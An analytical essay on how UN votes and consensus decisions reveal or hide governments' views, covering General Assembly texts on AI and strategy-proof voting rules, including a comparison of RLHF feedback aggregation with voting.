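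These effects are small. Even among the poorest states, a vote with the United States in favour and Russia against raised the chance of a strategic absence by about 0.4 percentage points. A single missed vote doesn't prove a motive either, since a mission with four diplomats may need its delegate elsewhere. The effects remained, however, when the researchers controlled for national income and delegation size, and when they counted only states that had voted earlier the same day.

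Even a small bias in who attends can change the recorded margin. Suppose 120 states vote yes and 20 vote no, while ten more that would have voted no stay away. The yes side then has 86 percent of the votes instead of 80. Most researchers who estimate states' preferences drop absences from their data, which treats those ten governments as if they had no opinion.

Absence is easiest to interpret when many states miss the same vote. In 1992, 58 states skipped the vote on a resolution on Antarctica but voted on the texts immediately before and after it. The Assembly had been criticising the countries that run the continent under the Antarctic Treaty, and most of those countries were refusing to take part.

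### What silence means under consensus

The members of the Antarctic Treaty decide by consensus at their meetings, so a proposal passes if nobody blocks it. In *How to Agree Without Agreeing*, van Elteren and Kleshnina (2026) use game theory to work out what a member's silence can mean under such a rule.

Each member can support a proposal openly, stand aside or block it. Let h be how much the member favours the proposal, with a negative number meaning that it is opposed. Taking any public stance costs Δ, and blocking costs a further c. The member gains b if the group reaches a decision, and blocking would cost it future cooperation worth F. Compared with standing aside, the other two choices are worth

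support: h − Δ

block: −h − Δ − c − b − F

The member stands aside if neither is above zero. In one of the paper's illustrations, Δ is 0.5, c is 0.25 and b is 0.5. A member then speaks in favour only if h is above 0.5, and blocks only if h is below −1.25 − F. If F is 1, the member stays silent whenever h is between −2.25, which is strong opposition, and 0.5, which is mild approval. Anywhere in that range, the record is the same and shows that the proposal passed.

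The proposer may also have weakened the text beforehand to satisfy whichever member was most likely to block it. The adopted text then shows how far the most reluctant member would go, and the other members may all have wanted something stronger. (In the General Assembly, where one state can't block a text, this effect is weaker.)

Proposals that fail leave even less of a record. Van Elteren and Kleshnina compared 366 proposals submitted to Antarctic Treaty meetings since 1991. At the meeting where they first saw a proposal, members adopted it 80 percent of the time if it revised an existing arrangement, but only 38 percent of the time if it would have created a new one. They put off many of the rest, or agreed to them without adopting a formal instrument. Someone who read only the adopted texts could conclude that the members cared little about new protection, when one or two governments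 might have been holding it up.

In the General Assembly, an objection only leads to a vote, so an objecting state can rarely expect to stop a text, and it may annoy the sponsors and draw attention to itself. A small state with mild doubts has almost no reason to object, so its silence is even weaker evidence of what it thinks than silence in the Antarctic meetings. A powerful state that wants its opposition on record has little to lose by objecting.

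A government can also let a text pass and then dissociate itself from all or part of it. In September 2024 Russia tried to amend the Pact for the Future, a declaration on reforming international cooperation. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider the amendment, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. Russia said it was distancing itself from the consensus. At the shipping talks in December 2026, Tonga attached a statement of its "fundamental concern" to the draft compromise text.

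These statements are better evidence than silence because a government has to go to some trouble to make one. But the lack of a statement doesn't show that a government agreed. Van Elteren and Kleshnina suggest a way to keep track of this uncertainty. Suppose that M texts passed by consensus. In D of them at least one member is known to have stood aside, and in E of them every member who responded is known to have spoken in favour. The share of texts on which somebody stood aside then lies between

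D / M and 1 − E / M

The Assembly adopted about 247 texts without a vote in 2024. If governments had dissociated themselves from 40 of these, and no text had the express support of every member, then between 16 and 100 percent of the texts had at least one state standing aside. A bare record of consensus therefore shows little about how often states stood aside.

### When consensus texts go to a vote

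Ignoring consensus texts causes a different error. Häge and Hug showed that measures of agreement based only on recorded votes can mislead, because the share of decisions an organisation takes by vote changes over time. Two states that voted the same way on 35 of the 95 texts put to a vote in 2024 would have a recorded agreement of 37 percent. Counting the 247 consensus texts as agreement too would raise it to 82 percent.

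Now suppose that one of the two governments asks for votes on 60 texts that would previously have passed without one, and votes against all of them while the other votes in favour. Their recorded agreement falls to 35 out of 155, or 23 percent, or to 65 percent if the remaining consensus texts are counted as agreement. This can happen without either government changing its mind, because the first may have disliked those 60 texts all along. Counting consensus as agreement doesn't solve the problem, since it treats every silent state as a supporter.

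The United States has been doing something like this since 2025. In March of that year, the Assembly voted 162 to 3, with 2 abstentions, to create an International Day of Peaceful Coexistence, the kind of proposal that normally passes without a vote. The United States, Israel and Argentina voted no, and the US delegate objected to the text's support for the UN's development goals.

As with the vote on consumer safety, the result is more informative about the dissenters than about the 162 states in favour, which would probably have accepted the text without a vote. Another 26 states did not vote. The main benefit of the vote is that other governments could show doubts without having to request one themselves, and two abstained. But a recorded vote also shows their choices to their blocs and to Washington.

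### Secret ballots

The Assembly holds its elections by secret ballot, including those for the rotating seats on the Security Council. Candidates spend years collecting promises of support, but they can't check whether governments keep them. In 1996 Australia lost to Sweden and Portugal after other governments broke their promises to support it, and its ambassador, Richard Butler, publicly accused those governments of lying.

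A candidate in a secret ballot can work out that some governments broke their promises to vote for it, but not which ones. If 140 governments promised their votes and it received only 110, at least 30 broke their word. If exactly 30 did, the chance that any particular government lied is about 21 percent, which is hardly enough to justify a quarrel with it. Secrecy protects governments that would rather vote for another candidate, although Eldar found that governments still trade votes in these elections.

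The economist Ernesto Dal Bó showed in 2007 why open votes can be cheap to buy. Suppose that adopting a text would cost each of the 193 member states $50 million, and that they care about nothing else. A patron who wants the text adopted promises to pay each state that votes yes $51 million if its vote is decisive and $1,000 if it is not.

Each state does better by voting yes, whatever the others do. If its vote is not decisive, it gains $1,000. If its vote is decisive, the text costs it $50 million, but the patron pays it $51 million. All 193 states therefore vote yes. No vote is then decisive, so the patron pays a total of $193,000 for a decision that costs the members $9.65 billion.

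The scheme depends on states believing the promise, and few patrons could credibly promise that much to so many. But a threat can work similarly, and if every government believes it and gives in, the patron never has to carry it out. The United States could threaten dozens of states at once over the shipping framework, although punishing them all would have been expensive for American ports and importers too.

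A secret ballot makes the scheme much harder to run, because a state could promise to vote yes, vote no, and still claim its $1,000. The patron could instead pay only if the text passed, but a state with the decisive vote would then want more than $50 million. Buying a majority of 97 states this way would cost nearly $5 billion.

A patron can still get around a secret ballot by offering $1,000 to every state on condition that the result is 193 to 0. A single no vote would show up in the total, so a state that expects all the others to vote yes has no reason to spoil the deal. A unanimous secret ballot also reveals how everyone voted. And a patron may be able to demand proof, such as a photograph of the marked ballot paper.

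In a model published in 2004, the political scientist David Stasavage examined negotiators whose constituents can't be sure that the negotiators share their interests. When bargaining in public, such a negotiator has an incentive to take a hard line to look loyal, even if the negotiator privately knows that a compromise would be better. Secrecy removes this incentive and makes compromise easier, but it also gives constituents less chance to discover that their representative has been working for somebody else.

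A secret ballot largely prevents allies, patrons and a government's own public from rewarding or punishing it for its vote. The government's interest in the outcome remains, but a government with little interest may not bother to form a judgment at all. Researchers also lose the record of who voted for what and have only a total. If secrecy made governments much more honest, that total would be more useful than a list of 193 named votes, but it still couldn't show what any one government thinks.

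A secret ballot also hides the vote from the delegate's own government. A diplomat whom another government has threatened with a visa ban could then safely ignore both the threat and instructions from home.

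## What the UN's votes on AI reveal

The UN General Assembly has voted on AI, or passed texts about it without a vote, every year since 2023. The table shows the main results as votes in favour, votes against and abstentions.

| Date | Subject | Proposed by | Result | Notable positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to 2026, yearly | Autonomous weapons | Austria and others | 152–4–11, 166–3–15, 164–6–7, then 163 in favour | United States in favour in 2024, against in 2025 |
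| March 2024 | Safe and trustworthy AI | United States | No vote | More than 120 co-sponsors |
| July 2024 | Help with AI for developing countries | China | No vote | United States in support |
| December 2025 | Military uses of AI | Netherlands, South Korea | 167–5–5 | United States against, after voting in favour in 2024 |
| December 2025 | AI in nuclear command systems | Mexico and others | 118–9–44 | Britain, France, Russia and the United States against |
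| February 2026 | Members of a scientific panel | UN Secretary-General | 117–2–2 | Ukraine abstained |
| November 2026 | Governance of AI | Russia | 79–57–47 | European Union and United States against |

The last result is from the Second Committee, and the full Assembly is due to take up that text in December 2026.

Delegations' explanations of their votes on AI suggest that many were deciding other questions, such as which UN body should hold a discussion. The vote totals alone would suggest that governments agree about almost everything to do with AI except Russia's proposals.

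### Two texts that passed without a vote

The United States led the first resolution in March 2024, and more than 120 states co-sponsored it, according to UN News' *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence* (2024). It calls on governments to protect personal data, safeguard human rights and monitor AI for risks. It also describes AI governance as "an evolving area" that needs more discussion, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Adopts Resolution on Closing Gap in Access to Artificial Intelligence* reports.

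China's resolution followed in July. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, said his country proposed it because the AI gap between rich and poor countries was widening, according to Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support*. Both resolutions cover only civilian uses.

Co-sponsoring a text is a deliberate act, so it is better evidence of support than staying silent while a text passes. But these texts were easy to support. Few governments would say in public that personal data needs no protection, and supporting the American resolution didn't require them to decide what should happen when privacy conflicts with, for example, a police investigation. The two consensuses also didn't settle any disagreements between the two sponsors. Fu used the same occasion to attack proposed American restrictions on investment in Chinese AI.

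### Military AI and the American switch

The resolution on military AI mainly provided for further talks between governments. It set up three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, and the Dutch delegate told the First Committee that the sponsors did "not presume a fixed endpoint", according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025).

Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against the General Assembly resolution on military AI. Klare (2025) reports in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the American delegation feared it would lead to a global regime with centralised control over a critical technology. Russia objected that the text promoted an "exclusively Western approach" and exaggerated the risks, since AI in weapons could reduce errors. It also thought the UN Disarmament Commission could hold the same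 discussion at no extra cost. The United States cast the same vote as Russia without sharing its objection that the text was too Western.

Iran abstained because it thought it was premature to say that existing international law fully applies to AI. It also distrusted the phrase "responsible application", which it saw as a way to restrict other countries. Belarus, which also abstained, complained that the text didn't define its key terms and that other UN bodies were already dealing with the subject.

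The committee also voted separately on 14 paragraphs, which helps to show what the opponents disliked. Two concerned responsible use, and the Russian delegate complained that the text required such use to be human-centred, reliable and trustworthy. They passed by 148–2–7 and 147–2–8, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Russia and Iran had both said they would vote against them. If they did, they cast the only two votes against, so the United States did not vote against either paragraph. The paragraph setting up the Geneva meeting drew three votes against, and the one on UN support for it drew four. So the United States probably objected more to the UN process than to the description of responsible AI, which fits its explanation of its vote.

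These separate votes are good evidence that the majority was real. Every paragraph received at least 143 votes in favour, so there was no gap like the one over the Japanese text on nuclear disarmament. Supporters of the AI text don't seem to have put up with parts they disliked. (The totals for paragraphs are lower than the total for the whole text mainly because at least 15 fewer delegations took part.)

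The American switch is easier to explain by the change of president than by anything governments learned about military AI between 2024 and 2025. Klare connects it with President Trump's aim of "global dominance" in AI. But the United States also voted against much else at the UN. In October 2026 it alone opposed a First Committee text on illegal trade in small arms, which passed by 178 votes to 1. The same resolution had passed without a vote in each of the four previous years, according to 日本時事新聞's *小型武器の非合法取引決議案、国連第一委で採択 賛成178、米国だけが反対* (2026). As with consumer safety, its votes against AI texts may partly have reflected opposition to the UN.

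### Who controls nuclear weapons

Of these texts, the one on nuclear command systems comes closest to addressing what AI should be allowed to do. The Assembly "demanded" that people keep control and oversight of these systems, including any that use AI, until nuclear weapons are eliminated. NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) names Mexico among the states that proposed it. Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against, according to the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025).

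These nine governments do not necessarily want machines to control nuclear weapons. In 2022 Britain, France and the United States had said, in a joint paper for a review of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that they would keep humans in control of any decision to use these weapons. They may have disliked the word "demanded", the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or the idea that other states should have a say in how they run their arsenals.

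The totals resemble those in older disputes about nuclear weapons. On the same day, the Assembly voted 119 to 45, with 12 abstentions, on the treaty that bans these weapons. The AI text had almost the same number of supporters, 118, but only nine states voted against it and 44 abstained. The totals don't establish that the same states were on each side. Plausibly, though, many governments followed their usual views on nuclear disarmament, except that most of the usual opponents abstained because they didn't want to be on record against human control. In that case, there might be considerable agreement with the text's central demand among the 44 states that abstained.

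### Forty scientists on one ballot

In August 2025 the Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both without a vote. The panel is to publish a yearly assessment of the evidence on AI's capabilities and risks. The following February the Secretary-General submitted a list of 40 experts for the panel, and the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions, according to UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026).

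The United States objected to the panel and the dialogue themselves, not to any particular expert. Its delegate called them a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and said the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. Only Paraguay voted with the United States. Two years earlier, the American government had sponsored a resolution calling for more discussion of AI governance.

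Ukraine objected to one expert, whom WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) identifies as Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. The Ukrainian delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and so might have a conflict of interest. Because all 40 names were on one list, Ukraine couldn't vote against him and for the other 39. It abstained, but joined a European Union statement welcoming the panel. Someone who saw only the abstention would probably misread Ukraine's view of the panel.

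The 117 votes in favour are hard to interpret too. The foreign ministries behind them probably had not each assessed 40 scientists. Many were probably showing support for the panel, or for the Secretary-General's right to choose its members. The Group of 77 and Mexico both regretted that anyone had asked for a vote. Another 72 member states cast no vote, far more than usual. Some might not have known in advance that there would be a vote on what looked like a routine appointment.

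### The Russian text of November 2026

Russia proposed its resolution on AI governance with Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea. RAPSI's *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН одобрил российский проект резолюции по ИИ* (2026) describes it as supporting the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. The resolution opposes a monopoly on AI by a few states or companies, calls for wider access for developing countries and leaves out military uses, according to Sputnik's *尽管西方反对，俄罗斯仍在联合国推动通过一项人工智能决议* (2026).

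Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026) reports that the text also says human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems. The American resolution of March 2024 has nearly the same sentence. No state asked for a vote on it then, but 32 months later 57 states voted against a text that contained it.

Their explanations, as reported in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), had little to do with how AI should behave. Ireland, speaking for the European Union, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and was an attempt to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had discussed the substance. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. The United Kingdom pointed out that the text didn't have consensus. The United States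 said the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches over others.

Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy ambassador to the UN, dismissed such reasons as tricks to put off important decisions. Governments do sometimes cite procedure to avoid attacking something popular. The explanations also leave out an obvious possible motive, that many of these governments didn't want to give Russia a diplomatic success while it was at war with Ukraine. But there is independent support for part of what they said. In February, the European Union welcomed the panel in a statement it also made on behalf of Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland. If all 27 EU members voted against the Russian text, at least 31 of the 57 votes against it came from states that had publicly welcomed the panel nine months before, so the panel was not what those states objected to.

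The 57 votes came from governments that wanted to protect the panel from Russian interference and from the United States, which thought the panel should not exist.

States with similar views also voted differently. Mexico wanted the Assembly to respect the mandates it had already given the panel and the dialogue, which sounds close to the EU's concern, but it voted in favour. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured money for poorer countries to take part properly in the next Global Dialogue, though it might well have agreed with everything in the text about AI.

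(Kommersant and Sputnik report 42 abstentions, whereas EconoTimes, citing the UN, reports 47. The committee recorded 183 and 184 votes on two other texts that day, and the higher figure would bring this one to 183, so 47 is more likely to be right.)

### Did the usual blocs hold?

The next table compares the result with four older votes in which Russia, China or both were on the opposite side from most Western governments. The 2024 figures are from the First Committee, as the UN reported them, and the 2025 figures are from the full Assembly.

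| Text | In favour | Against | Abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful uses of technology, 2024 | 102 | 53 | 25 |
| Arms control treaties, 2024 | 109 | 53 | 14 |
| No first placement of weapons in space, 2025 | 123 | 52 | 5 |
| Further measures against an arms race in space, 2025 | 121 | 50 | 7 |
| AI governance, 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 |

The number of votes against hardly varies, which suggests that the Western side held together as it usually does. The other side split over Russia's AI text, which received over 40 fewer votes in favour than either of the space texts, while abstentions rose by about as many. Even if all 79 votes in favour came from the Group of 77, more than 50 of its 134 members must have withheld their support.

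This choice was specific to this text, since the group's members were still voting together. On the same day, governments in the same committee rejected an amendment to a trade resolution by 110 votes to 50, with 5 abstentions, which is close to the usual division between North and South.

Western states do not oppose everything connected with Russia either. In 2025 the Assembly adopted a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, by 114 votes to 1, with 19 abstentions, according to the UN. Another text, on cooperation with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a security group that includes Russia and China, drew 27 votes against and 28 abstentions, according to the Swiss foreign ministry (EDA, 2025). Dislike of the sponsor may therefore have contributed to the 57 votes against the AI text, but it does not fully explain them.

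The abstentions are harder to explain. Some governments may have shared Mexico's worry about interfering with the panel. Others may have liked the text but not wanted to annoy Washington, which had begun to link aid to UN votes more openly. Still others may have had no opinion. Abstaining would make sense in all three cases.

The vote in the full Assembly could help to distinguish between them. Sputnik reports that Russia will keep promoting the text to other delegations until then. If the wording stays the same and a dozen of the abstaining states vote in favour a few weeks later, lobbying will be a more likely cause than a change in their views on AI. Even if all of them abstain again, the text could pass with the support of only 41 percent of UN members, because abstentions don't count as votes.

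### A large majority in New York and a consensus in Geneva

Support in the Assembly for a resolution on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without human intervention, has been stable. The resolution had 164 supporters in 2025 and 163 in autumn 2026, according to *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. Yet in November 2026, states at a conference in Geneva on the same subject failed to agree even to begin negotiating a treaty.

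The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Before the conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on rules to limit machines that kill without human control. The conference agreed instead to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without saying that it would be binding, according to the Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted negotiations to start by the end of 2026.

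When any of 128 parties can veto a decision, at least one is likely to object even if each is 99 percent likely to agree. The weak result in Geneva is therefore compatible with very wide support for a treaty, and campaigners said most countries supported working towards one.

The Geneva agreement was reached by consensus, so it doesn't show which states weakened it. Campaigners mainly blamed Russia and, to a lesser extent, the United States. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also attributes the result to opposition from large arms producers such as these two. The Assembly's recorded vote on the 2025 resolution makes this more believable, because both had voted against it, along with Belarus, Burundi, Israel and North Korea.

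The Assembly majority may overstate support for a treaty, though. The 2025 resolution only called on the parties in Geneva to finish drafting the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". A government that wanted a ban could vote for that, and so could one that wanted the talks to continue for another decade. A government developing such weapons could even vote in favour to please its public, relying on Russia to block any treaty in Geneva that would restrict its weapons programme.

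EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) describes governments as divided over whether to have binding rules or a less formal process. The Assembly could learn which governments favor which by voting on that question, but the resolution it has adopted each year lets them avoid it.

### Reasons to believe the votes

The best evidence that governments meant their votes on AI is that few followed the United States when it turned against the resolution on military AI in 2025. If most states had supported the resolution to please Washington, many should have switched too. Only four others voted against it, and one of those, Russia, had already done so the year before. South Korea continued to sponsor the resolution even though it depends on the United States for its defence.

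The dissenters also came from different blocs. The United States and Israel voted with Russia and North Korea on both military AI and autonomous weapons. Poland was the only EU member to abstain on autonomous weapons, and none voted against. Türkiye also abstained, although most of its NATO allies didn't. Voting with the EU would have been easier for Poland, but it might well have judged these weapons differently because there is a war next door.

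Governments also seem to care more about AI than they used to. According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), the Assembly's president, Khalilur Rahman, said that 128 delegations had talked about AI in the general debate of September 2026, up from five in 2022. That was more than had talked about climate change. A government that has worked out its own position for its president's speech is less likely to let other states decide its vote. But a government can mention AI in a speech without having a view on any particular resolution.

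### Reasons to doubt them

A stable majority is weaker evidence of states' judgments than it looks, because delegations often check how they voted last time and vote the same way. The four large majorities on autonomous weapons in four years may reflect a single decision that each capital made in the first year and then repeated.

Votes in favour of an easy text also reveal very little. Suppose a government that agrees with such a text votes for it 98 percent of the time, and one with serious doubts still does so 80 percent of the time, because opposing it would look bad and supporting it has no downside. If an observer initially considers agreement and doubt equally likely, a vote in favour raises the probability of agreement to only 55 percent, while any other choice lowers it to 9 percent. These percentages are invented, but the votes on military AI probably follow a similar pattern. They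 offer good evidence about the views of Belarus and Iran and much weaker evidence about those of the 167 states that voted yes.

The exception is the United States, which dissented so often that its explanations are much more informative than its votes. On the day the Second Committee approved the Russian text, for instance, the American delegation said it couldn't support a text on sand and dust storms because the text mentioned meetings in Tehran.

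Cross-bloc support may also be partly due to skilful drafting. The Dutch delegate said that feedback from consultations had helped shape the military AI text, and governments with quite different plans for their armed forces could all accept the resulting resolution.

On balance, the votes are believable as answers to the questions the Assembly asked. Most governments probably want to keep discussing military AI at the UN and want a scientific panel. It is much less clear whether the votes show what governments think about AI itself.

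### Few of the votes were about values

Most of the texts were about whether to hold a meeting, whom to appoint or which body should be in charge. None covered whether an AI system should follow its user's wishes or its government's when the two conflict, whether it should discuss political questions that a government would rather keep quiet, or whether it should refuse a lawful order that it has reason to think will kill civilians. Governments would disagree about these questions, and the answers would affect how companies build their systems.

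When the texts mention values, they use words nearly every government can accept, such as "human-centred", "trustworthy" and "inclusive". Russia complained about some of these words in the text on military AI, so they aren't entirely empty. But governments can support the same word while meaning different things by it. Officials in one country may think an AI system is trustworthy if it tells users the truth about their rulers, while officials in another may think such a system can't be trusted.

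Shared wording can reveal little about whether governments agree. The United States put the sentence on human rights in a resolution in 2024, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea put it in theirs in 2026. These four governments probably do not agree about what an AI system should do when a citizen asks it to help organise a protest.

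## Procedures that could bring votes closer to judgments

Almost any government can vote for "trustworthy" AI, so a vote on that question would reveal little under any procedure. If the General Assembly instead asked whether an AI system should refuse a lawful order that would probably kill civilians, governments would disagree, and some would have more reason to hide their views. Several procedures could reduce the incentive to hide them or help observers infer them afterwards, but none corrects every distortion.

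### Secret ballots

A secret ballot protects governments from threats, side payments and bloc pressure, but it leaves no record of how each government voted. For a question of value, the lack of that record may not matter much, since the total is enough to show how many governments hold a view.

It is difficult to get the Assembly to agree to a secret ballot. In October 2022 Russia asked for one on a resolution condemning its annexation of four Ukrainian regions, arguing that Western lobbying made it hard for governments to state their positions in public. The Assembly voted 107 to 13, with 39 abstentions, to hold a recorded vote, and two days later adopted the resolution by 143 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions. Russia's obvious interest in secrecy doesn't make its argument wrong. A small state that agreed with Russia's argument would have had to say so in an open vote, which would have suggested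 that the state had something to hide.

A standing rule requiring secret ballots on all questions of a certain kind would avoid this, because no government would have to ask for secrecy on a particular question. Voters would still have their own interests in the outcome.

### Taking the median

Some questions of value can be answered with a number. For example, governments might rate from 0 to 10 how ready an AI system should be to refuse a request that could harm a third party. If the Assembly averaged the answers, a government that wanted 6 and expected an average of 5 would do better to report 10 than 6.

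The median, the middle answer in order of size, removes this incentive. Suppose five states want 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9.

| What the states report | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 4, 5, 6, 9 (all honest) | 5.2 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 5, 10, 10 (the top two exaggerate) | 6.2 | 5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 6, 9 (the middle state has sold its answer) | 5.4 | 6 |

The states that want 6 and 9 are already above the median of 5, so reporting 10 wouldn't raise it. Either state could move the median only by reporting less than 5, which would move it further from what that state wants.

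A rule is strategy-proof if no voter can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that with three or more possible outcomes, almost no rule is strategy-proof unless one voter dictates the result. Their theorem does not rule out the median because the median needs to be strategy-proof only for single-peaked preferences, meaning that each voter has a favourite point and likes other points less the further they are from it in either direction. Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, showed that if voters report only their favourite points, every strategy-proof rule that is efficient and treats voters alike takes the median of their answers and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. Fixed ballots can act as a supermajority requirement. With two of them at 0, the five honest states would get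 4, the highest level that at least four of them want to reach.

A fixed ballot also helps when the number of voters is even, because the usual practice is to take the midpoint of the two middle answers, which brings back the incentive to exaggerate. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two voters, one who wants 0 and one who wants 1. The first can get exactly 0 by reporting −1.

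Diplomats might exaggerate anyway, because the advantage of honesty is hard to see. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that with three or more voters, taking the median answer fails a stricter test, under which the worst result of telling the truth must be at least as good as the best result of lying. Taking the lowest answer can pass that test, but it lets a single state keep the result low for everyone.

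The median offers no such protection against bribery. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, note that misreporting never helps a voter whose only goal is to bring the median closer to its own view. A government that has taken money has another goal, so this result doesn't cover it. In the last row of the table, a patron who wanted a higher number paid one state to report 6 instead of 5, which raised the median by one point.

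Bribery may even be easier under a median than under a mean. If 193 states had honest answers spread evenly from 0 to 10, and a patron paid the 20 states just below the middle to report 6.1, the median would rise from 5 to about 6, while the mean would rise by less than 0.2. Each bribed state would have to raise its answer by only a point or two, which few observers would notice. A median rule therefore works best with a secret ballot.

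Under this rule, a government that answers honestly still gives the number it wants, which may reflect its interests and not its judgment of what is right. If governments are estimating a fact, and each would change its answer on learning what the others know, the jurors' problem can return and the median may no longer be strategy-proof.

### Several linked questions

An assembly could take the median on each question separately. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (Jennings, Laraki and colleagues, 2021) extends the one-question results to several questions if preferences are separable, meaning that what a voter wants on one question doesn't depend on the answers to the others. Preferences about values for AI often aren't separable. For example, a government might accept wide police access to chat records only if courts had strong powers to review that access.

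Taking the median for each value separately can also produce a result that nobody wants. Suppose three states each divide 10 points among privacy, safety and free expression, and each gives all 10 to a different value. The median for each value is then 0.

One alternative is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the answers. In effect, every voter pulls the result towards its own answer with equal force. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that a single voter can move the mean anywhere it likes, while even a colluding minority cannot do this to the geometric median. But a voter can still change the direction of its pull by misreporting. In a simple case with three voters, a voter that answers honestly ends up about 15 percent further from its target than it would with a well-chosen lie, and in contrived cases the difference can be arbitrarily large.

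They also describe a possible vicious circle. The best lie tends to be closer than the honest answer to the line along which the others already disagree most, so if everyone lies, the answers all end up on that line and other differences disappear. At the UN this would probably turn a debate about several values into another contest between North and South.

### When many people train one model

AI developers have a similar problem. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers from a model, and the developer fits a scoring function to their choices and trains the model towards answers that score well. If people disagree about which answers are good, the scoring function acts as a voting rule. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that under ideal conditions the standard method ranks answers as the Borda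 count does, by how often people prefer each one to a randomly drawn alternative.

The Borda count is easy to manipulate. Suppose five governments rank three possible answers, with two points for a first place and one for a second. Three governments rank them A, B, C and two rank them B, A, C, so A beats B by 8 points to 7. If the two keep B first but pretend that A is the worst answer, A falls to 6 points and B wins.

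*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in the worst case, a single strategic person can make one existing method's result almost arbitrarily bad. In an example adapted from the paper, one party cares only about privacy and another only about openness. The first possible answer scores 0.5 on each, and the second scores 0.75 on privacy and 0 on openness. Honest reports favour the first answer, with a total of 1 against 0.75. But if the first party pretends to dislike openness as much as the other likes it, the two reports on openness cancel out, leaving only the privacy scores, and the second answer wins.

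Any method that fully prevents strategic voting achieves, in the worst case, at most 1/k of the best possible total benefit, where k is the number of people giving feedback. With 193 governments, that would be about half a percent. The proof uses Gibbard's and Satterthwaite's work, which shows that the only strategy-proof rules are those that follow one person or choose between two fixed options.

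The proposed compromise estimates how much weight each person puts on each feature of an answer and takes the median weight for each feature, with a cautious allowance for error. People gain less from lying as they each make more comparisons, and if the number of people also grows, the result approaches the best possible one. But this requires that the model can combine the features in any proportion, with no trade-offs between them, a condition that privacy and police access don't meet.

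States also have an incentive to exaggerate, and theirs is probably stronger. Conitzer and colleagues note that people may have less incentive to manipulate a vote if they don't know what the others want. Governments usually have a good idea of what other governments want. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators, who give the feedback, as strategic once they understand how the developer combines their answers, and foreign ministries would certainly study the formula. A developer can also stop using an unreliable annotator, while the UN has to keep all its members. And since Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that people care only about how the model behaves, their method would not stop a patron from paying for answers.

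Some governments may also have no judgment to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' responses often don't express any real preference, and the same is probably true of some small missions' votes on technical texts. A strategy-proof rule can't reveal a judgment that a government never formed, so it would help to let governments answer "no view" separately from abstaining.

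### Asking voters to predict one another

Most voters may be misled while a few know better. In 2017, Drazen Prelec and colleagues proposed asking people for both their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. For example, many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania and expect others to agree. Those who know it is Harrisburg also expect most people to get it wrong. Harrisburg therefore gets more votes than predicted, which makes it the "surprisingly popular" answer.

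This also solves the problem in the earlier pandemic example, in which a community that voted informatively would adopt the restrictive policy whatever the risk. By Bayes' rule, a member with a "high" signal should expect about 72 percent of the others to have one too, and a member with a "low" signal should expect about 63 percent to have a "high" one. The true share is 90 percent if the risk is high, which is above both predictions, and 60 percent if the risk is low, which is below both.

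Prelec's method assumes that people don't care which answer wins. Schoenebeck and Tao adapted it for voters who do. Each voter reports being definitely for the proposal, definitely against it, more inclined to accept it than before, or less inclined. Voters in the last two groups also predict what share of all voters will say "definitely for" or "more inclined". The mechanism assigns a prediction of 0 percent to every committed supporter and 100 percent to every committed opponent, then adopts the proposal if the actual share is higher than the median prediction. If more than half the voters are committed to one side, that side wins. Committed voters can't gain by lying, because the mechanism already treats them in the way that most helps their side.

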